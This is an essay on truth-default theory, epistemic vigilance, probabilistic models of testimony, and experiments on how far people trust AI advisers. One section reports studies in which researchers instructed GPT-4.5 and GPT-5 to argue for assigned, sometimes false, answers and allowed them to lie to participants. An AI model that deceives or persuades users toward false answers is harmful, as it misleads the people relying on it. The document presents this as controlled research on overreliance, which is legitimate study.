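The traveller who sets off for Platform 4 without thinking about the man's map takes a risk. But thinking about it would help her only if she could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Timothy Levine, the communication researcher who developed truth-default theory, argues that people are bad at telling the difference and do better by trusting.

### How the truth default works

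Levine holds that speakers also have a default, which is to be honest unless they have a reason not to be. A listener doesn't think about whether the speaker is lying until something makes her suspicious.

According to Levine's 2014 article, a listener may become suspicious if the speaker has an obvious motive to lie, looks shifty, contradicts himself or says something that conflicts with what she knows, or if somebody else warns her about him. Any of these triggers makes her look for evidence that he is lying, and if she finds too little she goes back to believing him. So someone who has left the default can still show a truth bias. In Levine's first experiment, published with Steven McCornack in 1990, even the participants the researchers had made most suspicious tended to answer "true".

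Levine at first thought this bias came from lazy thinking, but he came to see it as useful. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, he argues that if people couldn't assume honesty, they would have to assess every piece of information they received, which he calls "an unthinkable burden". This shows that people can't check everything, but they could still check much more than they do. He also argues that most people are honest most of the time, so a listener who believes them will usually be right.

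Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan (2021) tracked 632 people for 91 days and found that lies made up 7% of their communication, or about two lies per person per day. Almost 90% were little white lies, so serious lies were a little under 1% of what people said. These figures depend on people admitting their lies. Participants also varied widely. About three-quarters consistently lied very little, while the top 1% told more than 15 lies a day, according to UAB, Levine's university at the time.

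### The arithmetic of honesty

Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined results from 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without training or special equipment. In a typical study, they judged messages of just under a minute from strangers. Across the studies, they were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly judged about 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, a gap Levine calls the veracity effect.

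In 343 of the 384 groups of judges, exactly half of the messages were lies, a far larger share than most people meet in a day. Levine and Hee Sun Park pointed out that if judges do better on truths than on lies, their overall accuracy depends on the share of messages that are true. If nine messages in ten are honest, a judge with these averages gets 0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47% ≈ 60% right, while someone who believes everything gets 90% right.

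| Share of honest messages | Typical judge | Someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.4% | 10% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 50% |
| 90% | 59.6% | 90% |
| 93% | 60.0% | 93% |

Believing everything becomes the better policy once more than about 55% of messages are honest. A person who judges each message catches some lies, which the believer never does, but she also rejects many truths. If 900 out of 1,000 messages are honest, she catches 47 of the 100 lies and wrongly rejects 351 truths, so she is right only 12% of the time when she calls a message a lie.

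The calculation assumes that the share of messages that are lies doesn't affect how people judge each one. That is unlikely, because people who notice that nearly everyone is honest will probably answer "true" more often. But this would bring them closer to believing everything, which is Levine's point.

Bond and DePaulo's results also show how little laboratory studies can reveal about whether people believe by default. Their judges called only about 57% of messages true and doubted 39% of the honest ones, which does not suggest a habit of trust. Levine can reply that the experimenters had asked the judges to look for lies, which would stop anyone from believing by default. But then researchers cannot observe the default by asking people whether a statement is true. David Clare and Levine tried to avoid this problem by asking open questions and counting how often people mentioned honesty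 unprompted, which they seldom did. People may still notice signs of dishonesty without mentioning them, or even without being aware of it.

### Trust on a crowded street

Dan Sperber and six colleagues think people constantly guard against being misinformed, using a set of mental processes they call epistemic vigilance. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) starts from the different interests of speakers and listeners. A listener wants true and relevant information, but a speaker wants to produce some effect on the listener, and a false statement will sometimes do that better than a true one.

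Honest mistakes alone might not make vigilance worthwhile, because other people are wrong no more often than we are and know things we don't. But if listeners believed everything, speakers would gain by deceiving them whenever their interests differed, and listening could stop being worth the effort. Since people still listen to each other, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners can adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average, and that this ability evolved together with human communication.

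This argument suggests that the base-rate calculation is incomplete, because it treats the share of honest messages as fixed. If people are honest partly because they expect others to catch them lying, a population that stopped checking might not stay 90% honest for long. However, checking can discourage lies even when it happens after the conversation. For example, a man who sends travellers to the wrong platform for fun may be caught when one of them comes back.

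Sperber's group also ask how people could recognise a reason for suspicion if they weren't already vigilant. Someone who never looks at the departures board won't notice that it contradicts the stranger. They compare trust in conversation to walking down a crowded street. We aren't afraid of the strangers around us, but we keep track of where they are going and adjust our path when one of them isn't looking, usually without being aware of it. On this view, a listener can work out what a statement means and assess whether to trust it at the same time, and either process can interrupt the other.

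Like Hasson's group, they attribute Gilbert's results to his uninformative sentences, which gave students no reason to make the effort to be vigilant. If the students had to guess later, "true" was a sensible answer, since somebody had asserted the sentence.

Children also have to develop vigilance. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds preferred information from a kind person to information from a mean one, but children didn't understand that what a liar told them was false until they were four. Young children therefore seem to choose whom to trust before they understand what a lie is.

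Sperber and Levine disagree less than they seem to. A background process that does almost nothing until something odd happens is hard to distinguish from believing by default until something triggers suspicion. They differ over what happens when nothing seems wrong. Levine thinks the listener isn't assessing the speaker at all, while Sperber thinks the listener is assessing him and finding him acceptable. They also differ over which mistakes to expect. Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, has since argued that people are more likely to reject good information than to accept bad information.

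### Do people trust the news too much?

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, tested whether people more often believe false headlines or doubt true ones. They combined 67 publications in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false headlines. Fact-checkers had identified nearly all of the false headlines as false.

They measured discernment, which is the average rating of true headlines minus the average rating of false ones, and scepticism bias, which compares how far people's ratings of each kind were from the ideal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ideal is to rate every true headline 1 and every false headline 0. Before weighting for study size, the average ratings were 0.60 for true headlines and 0.36 for false ones. Ratings of true headlines were therefore 0.40 below the ideal and ratings of false ones 0.36 above it, so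 people doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news.

In the full analysis, discernment was 1.12 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen true headline gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one nearly eight times in ten. There was also a small scepticism bias of 0.32, the opposite of a truth bias. Among the 42,074 participants whose individual answers were available, 80% rated true headlines higher than false ones on average. In the same group, 59% leaned towards scepticism and 35% towards belief.

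This supports Mercier, but it is weak evidence against a truth default. The researchers asked readers to rate accuracy, which gave them a reason to consider whether a headline was false, and Pfänder and Altay acknowledge that this may have made readers more discerning. Levine also developed his theory for people talking to each other. News readers have other reasons for doubt, since trust in journalists is low in much of the world and politicians have spent years calling accurate reports fake.

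The direction of the bias also depends on how researchers choose the headlines. In three of the publications, researchers automatically collected headlines from news outlets as they appeared, and participants and fact-checkers then rated them. The 10,170 participants, all in the United States, were worse at telling true from false than those in the other studies, and they erred towards believing. One likely reason is that fact-checking websites often pick stories that already look suspicious, so people tested on false stories from those sites may seem more sceptical than they are when they read the day's news.

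People were about equally good at telling true headlines from false ones whichever political side the headlines favoured, but they were much more sceptical of headlines that favoured the other side. Their scepticism bias was 0.58 for those headlines and −0.20 for headlines that favoured their own side, though the second figure was not reliably different from zero. This gap could reflect prejudice, but it could also be reasonable, since people should find a claim less likely if it conflicts with something they have good reason to believe.

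### How much should one report change your mind?

Probability theory can show how much a reader should believe a claim, given how plausible it is and who made it. A simple model of a report needs three numbers:

- *p* is the probability of the claim before anyone reports it. It stands for plausibility.
- *r* is the chance that the source tracks the truth, meaning that he asserts the claim if it is true and doesn't if it is false. It stands for credibility.
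- *a* is the chance that a source who does not track the truth would assert the claim anyway.

With probability *r*, the source tracks the truth and asserts the claim exactly when it is true. With probability 1 − *r*, the source doesn't track the truth and asserts the claim with probability *a*, whether or not the claim is true. The chance of hearing the claim is therefore *r* + *a*(1 − *r*) if it is true and *a*(1 − *r*) if it is false.

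A true claim followed by a report has probability *p*(*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)), and a false claim followed by a report has probability (1 − *p*)*a*(1 − *r*). These add up to *pr* + *a*(1 − *r*), the chance of hearing the report at all. Dividing the probability of a true report by this total gives the probability that the claim is true once somebody has reported it:

P(true | report) = *p*(*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)) / (*pr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

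Suppose a source is 80% likely to track the truth (*r* = 0.8) and would otherwise assert the claim half the time (*a* = 0.5). The source's report would raise the claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.90, but from 0.01 to only 0.083.

The second result is easier to see with 1,000 claims, 10 of them true. The listener hears 9 of the true claims and 99 of the 990 false ones, so only 9 of the 108 reports are correct. The source was tracking the truth in 8 of those 108 reports, so the chance that he is reliable falls from 0.80 to 0.074. An implausible claim is therefore a reason to doubt the source as well as the claim, which may be why readers lost respect for the astronomer who called the sun a planet.

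| Probability before the report | Probability after the report | Chance that the source is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.074 |

Suppose a listener does this calculation perfectly and accepts any claim that ends up more likely true than false. She will accept everything this source tells her unless it had less than a one-in-ten chance of being true to begin with, and most of what people tell each other is far more plausible than that. An observer would see her accept one ordinary remark after another, reject a strange one and then become suspicious of the speaker. This would look like a truth default with triggers, even though she weighed every claim in the same way.

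The number *a* matters as much as the other two. There are a dozen platforms, so "Platform 4" starts with a probability of one in twelve, but a stranger who doesn't know the answer is also unlikely to pick 4. With *p* and *a* both at one in twelve and *r* at 0.8, the traveller should give his answer a probability of about 0.82. In the same way, a claim with a prior probability of 0.01 rises to 0.80 instead of 0.083 if an unreliable source would assert it only 1% of the time. An odd story therefore deserves more belief when an unreliable source would be unlikely to make it up, and less when the source would tell it whether or not it was true, as a salesman might.

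The model is crude. It treats a source as either entirely reliable or not reliable at all, and a listener who overestimates *r* will get a confident wrong answer from it. People don't carry such numbers in their heads, but they may behave roughly as if they did. Chris Street, who also developed the informed Cartesian account, proposes this in his adaptive lie detector account. He argues that people combine what they know about a speaker with what they expect from people in general, and give more weight to whichever is more informative.

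Levine and Street (2024) compared the two theories in *Lie–truth judgments* and found that they lead to many of the same predictions about behaviour. In Levine's theory, people believe what they are told unless something triggers disbelief, whereas in Street's they reach both judgments by the same process. If Street is right, people should lean towards judging statements to be lies where lying is common. Some studies have found this, though Levine has never seen it in his own data. People's belief should also rise and fall gradually with the credibility of the source, even when nothing seems wrong. Rouet's students showed this pattern with the uncertain statements about James Bond, but Levine could say that being asked to judge the statements had already stopped them believing by default.

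### When is a cue worth using?

A cue, such as a confident tone or a nervous laugh, is useful only if it occurs more often with true claims than with false ones, or the reverse. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing the cue if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose speakers sound confident in 80% of their true claims and 40% of their false ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a confident tone doubles the odds that a claim is true. Even odds become two to one, a probability of 67%. Now suppose speakers also sound confident in 80% of their false claims. The ratio is 1, and a listener learns nothing from the tone. Most true claims still come with a confident tone, so people can keep relying on it without noticing that it is worthless as a cue. If confidence is more common with false claims than with true ones, people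 who rely on it judge claims less accurately than if they had ignored it.

In the model of a report, the report is itself a cue. With *r* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.5, the listener hears 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, a ratio of 9. Hearing a claim therefore raises its odds from 1 to 99 to 9 to 99, a probability of 0.083, as before. If a second source of the same quality makes the claim independently, the odds rise to 81 to 99, a probability of 0.45. If the second source only repeats what the first one said, the odds stay at 9 to 99.

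Most of the cues that people use to spot liars have ratios close to 1. Researchers have tested 158 of them and found that nearly three-quarters had no connection with lying. The best-known example is avoiding eye contact, which people around the world believe is a sign of lying. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) examined whether people choose the wrong cues or have few good ones to choose from. According to the paper, listeners strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of .59), but an incompetent manner can also be a sign of nerves.

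Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they badly want others to believe them. They suggest that anyone who worries about being believed starts to look like the stereotype of a liar, tormented and fidgeting, even when telling the truth. If so, these signs reflect how much is at stake for the speaker, not whether he is lying.

A judge's overall verdict also has a likelihood ratio. Bond and DePaulo's judges judged 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies, so a verdict of "lie" multiplied the odds that a message was a lie by only 1.2. If one message in ten is a lie, the ratio would have to exceed 9 for that verdict to make a lie more likely than the truth. A listener who weighed her impressions properly would therefore ignore them and believe nearly everyone.

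More effort doesn't seem to improve these impressions much. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, students in San Diego recorded 200 videos in which they told the truth or lied about a news event. Online participants had an incentive to judge the videos correctly but still did little better than chance. Being stricter doesn't help either. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo combined, the groups that caught more lies also tended to reject more truths (a correlation of −.53), which suggests they were more suspicious rather than more perceptive.

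News readers do better because they have better cues. People's trust in news outlets closely matches fact-checkers' ratings, and false stories tend to be more sensational and politically slanted than true ones. So the same person can have good reason to judge headlines on their merits and also to believe a stranger who tells them which platform their train leaves from.

### May we believe people without a reason?

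Philosophers have argued about when a listener is entitled to believe what others tell her, a question they call the problem of testimony. This is separate from what listeners actually do, though philosophers on each side have used claims about psychology in their arguments.

Seventeenth-century philosophers tended to distrust testimony. John Locke wrote that other men's opinions make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. In 1764, Thomas Reid argued instead that people need no further justification for believing what others tell them, because God gave them both a tendency to speak the truth and a matching tendency to believe. The contemporary philosopher Tyler Burge defends a similar view without the theology. As Sperber and colleagues explain, he thinks we may accept any intelligible statement that someone presents as true "unless there are stronger reasons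 not to". He compares testimony to memory, since speech carries what a person learned to someone else just as memory preserves it for later, and people can rely on memory without first proving that it is reliable.

David Hume thought that listeners do need a reason to believe what they are told, and that experience provides it. In his essay on miracles, he argued that we trust witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts. We should therefore trust them only as far as their record justifies, and less if the claim is unlikely. He concluded that no testimony can establish a miracle unless it would be a greater miracle for the testimony to be false. The model of a report leads to the same conclusion, because a listener should believe an unlikely claim only if she would have been even less likely to hear it if it were false.

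Elizabeth Fricker agrees with Hume that trust needs support, but she thinks the listener needs grounds only for believing that this speaker is sincere and knows about this subject, not that testimony in general is reliable. The listener can get these grounds by watching the speaker for signs that he can't be trusted, and may do this without being aware of it.

Burge requires only that the traveller at the station understand the stranger and have no good reason to doubt him. Hume requires her to have learned from experience that strangers in stations are usually right. Fricker requires her to pay enough attention to the stranger that she would notice if he seemed confused or insincere.

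Hume's condition is hard to meet. The philosopher Tony Coady, who defends Reid's side, objected that nobody has personally checked more than a tiny fraction of reports against the facts, and that most of what we know about other people's reliability comes from what people have told us. Small children would find it even harder, since they learn nearly everything from adults before they have a track record to judge them by. If three-year-olds don't yet understand that a liar's statement is false, they can hardly have ruled out that their parents are lying.

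Burge's condition is easy to meet, perhaps too easy. Suppose the traveller finds an unsigned note on a bench that reads "Edinburgh train: Platform 4". She has no reason to doubt it, so Burge's view allows her to believe it. Fricker's view does not, because the traveller has no idea who wrote the note, when, or whether the writer knew the platform. Most people would probably check the departures board, which suggests that they want at least some reason to think a source is reliable. In a conversation they usually have one, so the two views seldom differ in practice. A listener also has to stay alert to notice Burge's "stronger reasons", which is close to what Fricker asks.

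Levine's defence of the truth default combines both views. His listener trusts without reasons, as Reid and Burge allow. But he argues that she does well to trust based on the observed share of honest messages, which is the kind of evidence Hume wanted. Someone who knows Serota's figures can therefore have good reason to think the listener's habit works, even if the listener has never thought about it. That reason holds only as long as the people around her are about as honest as the people Serota studied.

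### When does trusting by default fail?

Believing by default fails most clearly when fewer messages are honest. Once the share of honest messages drops below about 55%, someone who believes everything does worse than Bond and DePaulo's unimpressive judges. Even a high overall share can mislead her, because people lie more when they have a reason to. A man who tells the truth 93% of the time may tell most of his lies when negotiating the price of his car. For the claims that matter most to her, she needs to know how often people with something to gain are honest.

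Believing by default also fails when acting on a false claim would be much worse than ignoring a true one. If a claim has probability *P*, a listener should act on it only if *P* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *T*), where *F* is how bad it is to act on a false claim and *T* is how bad it is to ignore a true one. If the two are equally bad, *P* only has to be above 0.5, and the word of someone who is right nine times in ten is enough. But suppose a fellow walker tells her that a mushroom is safe to eat, and eating a poisonous one is 99 times as bad as missing a good one. *P* then has to be above 0.99, so she needs a more reliable source than that.

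Even poor judgment can be worth relying on when believing a lie would do enough harm. When nine messages in ten were honest, the typical judge rejected 351 truths while catching 47 lies, or about seven and a half truths for each lie. That is worthwhile if believing a lie does more than seven and a half times as much harm as rejecting a truth, but not if it only causes an awkward moment. Looking the claim up would usually be better than either judging it or believing it by default, if that takes little effort.

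Believing by default is least safe when the source controls the cues that listeners use to judge it. A listener who trusts until something seems wrong relies on noticing signs that a claim is false, and a skilled liar hides those signs. Suppose that 95% of genuine callers from her bank know her account number and only 5% of fraudsters do. Knowing the number is then strong evidence that a caller is genuine, with a likelihood ratio of 19. If fraudsters start buying stolen account numbers and 95% of them know hers too, the ratio drops to 1, even though the calls sound the same to her. The same can happen to any cue that is easy to fake, including the fluent tone of an AI system's answer.

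Paying closer attention to the caller won't help her at that point, because he has chosen to show her everything she can notice about him. She needs evidence he doesn't control, which she can get by hanging up and ringing the number printed on her bank card, just as the traveller can check the departures board.

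## Do people start out believing what an AI system tells them?

Suppose the traveller asks a chatbot instead of a stranger. She gets a fluent answer and sees no obvious reason for the chatbot to lie, but she has no face to read and can't tell whether the answer is based on a timetable. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce a fitting reply to whatever a user writes, and their wrong answers often sound just like their right ones.

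In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test how far people rely on an AI assistant before they know how accurate it is, and what makes them stop. They registered their predictions in advance.

### Five questions and an adviser

The researchers wrote 30 questions with two possible answers each, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. In one, a person in a canoe in a swimming pool drops a rock from the canoe into the water, and students have to say whether the pool's water level goes up or down. It goes down, because a rock in the canoe pushes aside its own weight in water, while a sunken rock pushes aside only its own volume. In a trial run, 19% of students got this right. Across all 30 questions, they were right 47% of the time, slightly less than the 50% expected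 from guessing.

In the experiments, each participant answered the 30 questions, said how sure she was of each answer, and then discussed five of them by text message with "an advisor". She had been very sure of her answers to the first four, two of which were right and two wrong. After up to five minutes of discussion she answered again.

The adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. The researchers told it to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time with some students, twice with others, and never with others. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer, so the students' final choices show how much its record affected their willingness to follow it. The students' instructions didn't say that the adviser was an AI system, but they warned that it "may not always be correct",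 and the consent form mentioned deception.

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students saw the correct answer after each discussion, while the 128 students in the second did not. In both, the fifth question was one that the student had been very unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion much harder. Its fifth question was the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so anyone who followed the adviser gave up a correct answer. Half of these students had no discussion and saw only a one-line hint that named an answer.

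The table gives the percentage who ended up with the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| | Adviser right on all four earlier questions | Right on two | Wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure student, discussion, feedback | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| Unsure student, discussion, no feedback | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| Sure student, discussion, feedback | 67 | – | 21 |
| Sure student, discussion, no feedback | 38 | – | 48 |
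| Sure student, hint, feedback | 25 | – | 6 |
| Sure student, hint, no feedback | 19 | – | 16 |

Students who saw the correct answers learned which advisers to follow. On the last question, both advisers were wrong. Among the sure students, 67% followed the adviser that had always been right until then, and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. The 67% is a measure of overreliance, because the adviser's good record had made students more likely to accept its wrong answer.

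Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The always-wrong adviser persuaded 48% of the students who were sure, and the always-right one persuaded 38%, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = .351).

This failure to learn is weaker evidence of gullibility than it might seem, because the students had very little to learn from. Each student had been sure of all four of her earlier answers. The always-right adviser and the always-wrong adviser each agreed with two of those answers and disputed the other two. Without feedback, a student could tell the advisers apart only by the quality of their arguments. People who ask a chatbot about their own work or home town may have more to judge it by.

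In the second experiment, when the adviser disputed one of the first four answers, the always-right adviser persuaded the student 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53%, so students did notice some difference. Yet students who had resisted false arguments were no more guarded on the fifth question. They seem to have kept their own answers without concluding that the adviser was unreliable.

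### Did trust have to be earned?

Students relied heavily on the model from the first question, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary until the model had proved reliable. When the adviser in the first experiment disputed a student's first answer, it persuaded 80% of those in the always-right group, 77% in the half-right group and 56% in the always-wrong group. By the fourth question, after feedback, the figures were 95%, 54% and 35%. In the second experiment, where nobody saw the correct answers, reliance didn't change systematically from one question to the next.

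The researchers conclude that trust in these systems "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained". The high start is well supported, but the claim that trust is not gained is less certain, because a rate that starts at 80% has little room to rise. In their fourth experiment, the rate for an always-right AI adviser rose from 83% on the first question to 90% on the last, which was not significant. But the adviser argued for true answers more often on the first question than on the last, which raised the starting figure. A comparison that corrected for this showed a rise from 74% to 90% (p = .041), though another method of correction left the rise short of significance.

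### A default, a good argument or sensible deference?

A student who follows the adviser on the first question may trust it by default, find its arguments convincing, or think that almost any answer is better than her own guess.

For the unsure students, deference is enough to explain the result. When two people disagree about a question with two answers, it makes sense to go with whoever is likelier to be right. Before the last discussion in the first experiment, students' average confidence was 21% on a scale where the researchers treated 0% as a pure guess, which amounts to giving their own answer about a 60% chance. Suppose such a student thinks that the adviser is right 80% of the time and that its mistakes are unrelated to hers. Once they disagree, the probability that the adviser is right is

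0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

and she should switch. In the second experiment, whose students were about as unsure, 89% did.

The same calculation gives a different result for a student who is 95% sure, which amounts to giving her answer a 97.5% chance of being right. The adviser's chance of being right is then about 9%, so the student should keep her answer. Yet more than four in ten of the students without feedback in her position gave up their answer. Either they thought the adviser was almost never wrong, or they were less certain than their ratings implied.

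The students had good reason to be less certain of their own answers. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Students who received feedback learned this when the computer showed them that two of their four confident answers were wrong. Those in the always-right group had also seen the adviser get all four right. It was reasonable for them to follow the adviser on the fifth question, even though the researchers had arranged for their own answers to be right that time.

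But deference cannot explain everything. In the first experiment, 61% of the unsure students followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance. Afterwards they rated such advisers 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, so their trust had fallen much further than their reliance on the advice.

Students in the hint condition saw only "The LLM Assistant says" and an answer, with no reasons, so the hints help to separate the effect of the adviser's arguments from the effect of its answer alone. If people accepted whatever an AI system told them, a hint should have worked nearly as well as a discussion. Across the third experiment, discussions persuaded 42% of students and hints persuaded 17%. When the adviser had a perfect record, discussions persuaded 67% and hints 25%. Most of the adviser's influence on students who were sure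 of their answers therefore came from the content of its messages.

Both hints and discussions had more influence when the adviser had a good record, and the researchers found no clear sign that the record mattered more in discussions. Students could have trusted the adviser as they would a barometer that had been right all week, without forming a relationship with it.

Without feedback, bare hints still moved between 16% and 19% of students off an answer they had been nearly certain of, when about 3% would have switched by chance. But the test left out the people for whom a default would matter most, because Jones and colleagues gave hints only on questions where students were confident. A confident student already has a reason to doubt an adviser who contradicts her, so even under the truth default she should often reject the hint. A student with no idea about canoes and rocks might accept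 a bare hint nearly every time, but this could be default trust or good sense. The wording also differed, since the instructions called the hint a message from "an experimental AI assistant", which may have put some students on their guard.

True arguments also persuaded students more often than false ones, at least when the students knew something about the question. Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last discussions from all four experiments, where the adviser's truthfulness did not depend on its record. AI advisers persuaded people of true answers 81% of the time and of false ones 71%. The estimated gap was about one percentage point for people who were 50% sure of their own answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% sure. Richter's group found much the same pattern with statements about soft soap and krypton.

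Part of that gap arose because GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned a false answer in the middle of an argument. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day nine. The researchers told the model to argue for day five, which is much harder to defend than a false answer about a canoe. The model gave in more than half the time, presumably because anyone who counts back one day can see the mistake.

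The experiments show that students were initially very willing to rely on the adviser, but they don't test Gilbert's claim. Students recorded their answers only after the discussion, so the experiments don't show what students believed when they first read the adviser's message.

### Surrender and "I don't know"

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition, called System 1, and slow deliberation, called System 2. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) add a System 3, reasoning that takes place outside the brain, in a machine. They predict that people will often engage in "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny in place of their own intuition and reasoning. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they consider System 3 at least as influential in present-day decisions as the other two.

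Their three preregistered experiments, with 1,372 participants, used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Most people's first thought is ten cents, but the right answer is five. Questions like this suit the theory because they have a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes a little work to find, and a person who has an AI system at hand can ask it instead of trusting their first thought or doing the work.

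A wrong final answer isn't enough to show that someone surrendered, because surrender concerns how people arrive at an answer. Someone who reads an argument closely and is wrongly convinced by it has made a mistake without surrendering. The students who talked to GPT-4.5 could have been doing either. Across all the conversations that Jones and colleagues recorded, the person receiving advice asked probing questions in about half and openly disagreed in 31%, which is more than minimal scrutiny. The difference between hints and discussions also suggests that the reasons people were given mattered. However, people who said they enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, while those who rated themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were not. Some of the people who enjoy effortful thinking less may therefore have given in because following an argument was too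 much trouble.

Another experiment let people decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to say they didn't know, even though the advice was nearly always wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. This seems to count against the informed Cartesian account, since people could stay undecided but did so less often when they had AI advice.

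That doesn't refute the account, because a confident answer is evidence, and participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions on which the AI would fail. The paper leaves the cause open. People may trust the AI, having an answer in front of them may make it seem less risky to commit to one, or fluent wording may prevent the feeling of doubt that would normally make them pause. Only the first would be a default of trust. The study also doesn't show whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right.

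### Do people believe AI systems more readily than other people?

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, with human advisers. They recruited adults in the United States with an average age of 37 and showed them the correct answer after each discussion. The human advisers were other participants who had answered the same questions and then had to argue for an answer the computer assigned to them.

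Over all five questions, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including questions where the adviser backed the answer they already had. The gap was wider when the adviser disputed someone's first answer. GPT-5 then succeeded 83% of the time and the human advisers 50%.

This does not establish that people prefer AI advisers. Participants weren't told whether their adviser was a human or an AI system, though 94% of those talking to GPT-5 guessed correctly. Among those with a human adviser, 53% thought they were talking to an AI system, but they were persuaded about half the time, as were those who thought their adviser was human. If believing that an adviser is an AI system made people much more trusting, those who believed it should have been persuaded more often.

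GPT-5 was also better than the human advisers at defending its answers. Its messages were about four times as long as theirs, and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. When the human advisers defended a true answer, they made false statements in support of it in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One of them said that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The experiment compared GPT-5 with amateurs who often didn't understand the answer they were defending, and a physics teacher might have done as well as the model.

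A good record helped only the AI adviser. On the last question, people followed GPT-5's advice 90% of the time if it had been right on every earlier question, and 55% if it had been right on half of them. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%. Perhaps people expect a machine to keep performing as it has, or perhaps the human advisers' poor explanations cancelled out the trust they had gained by being right.

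This pattern may help reconcile two older findings. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they would do better to use it. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. Someone who trusts a machine until it errs could show appreciation in one experiment and aversion in another. But the early studies mostly used fixed advice, such as a number or a yes or no, which couldn't include arguments that might regain people's trust. In the conversations with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, people often went along with an adviser they had already seen fail.

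### Does an AI label lower belief?

If people trusted AI systems by default, labeling a text as AI-generated should not make them more critical of it. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Label Over Logic?* with 505 adults in the United States. Each participant read 32 comments on news stories and rated how logical they were from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that people in Nepal should stay afraid of snakes because the fear has a long tradition.

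Participants saw the same comments under different labels. One group read that a human had written them, another that an AI system had, and two more that one had helped the other write them. A fifth group saw no label.

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
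| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

The ratings of sound comments hardly differed between the groups. People who saw no label were about as critical as those who saw the "AI" label, so the "human" label changed people's judgment, by making bad arguments look better. Comparing only the two labels would wrongly suggest that people become warier when they learn that a text comes from a machine. People in the two groups with the higher ratings also finished about three minutes sooner, which may mean that they read less carefully.

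It isn't obvious why the word "human" mattered so much, since most readers would presumably assume that a person wrote an unlabelled comment on a news site. Perhaps people who take part in online studies in 2026 no longer assume this. The participants had also just read an introduction to logical fallacies and knew that they were supposed to judge the reasoning. The experiment shows that an AI label doesn't guarantee belief, but not how critically they would have read if they hadn't been asked to look for flaws.

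What people want from a text probably matters too. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which readers rated news and other writing lower when AI was involved, and others in which people making decisions relied on AI systems or even preferred them. A reader may care whether a comment under a news story expresses a real person's opinion, while a traveller looking for a platform number has less reason to care whether a person or an AI provides it.

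### Is AI text wearing down people's trust?

Another worry is that fluent machine-written text will make people suspicious of everything they read. The title of Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) suggests that this is already happening. In their study, 154 people gave 918 ratings, about six each, of short news fragments written by humans or language models. Participants used one slider to rate how genuine a fragment seemed and another to indicate whether they thought a person or a machine had written it.

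On average, participants rated human and machine fragments about the same on both sliders. People who said they were familiar with fake news were somewhat better at judging the source (a correlation of .35), while political views made little difference. Loth and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations and that only an experiment could show what causes what.

The study could not detect erosion. That would require showing that people trust text less than they used to, or that they trust it less after reading machine-written text than after reading something else. Loth and colleagues had no earlier measurements and no comparison group. They also asked people to judge whether each fragment was fake, which would itself suspend a truth default.

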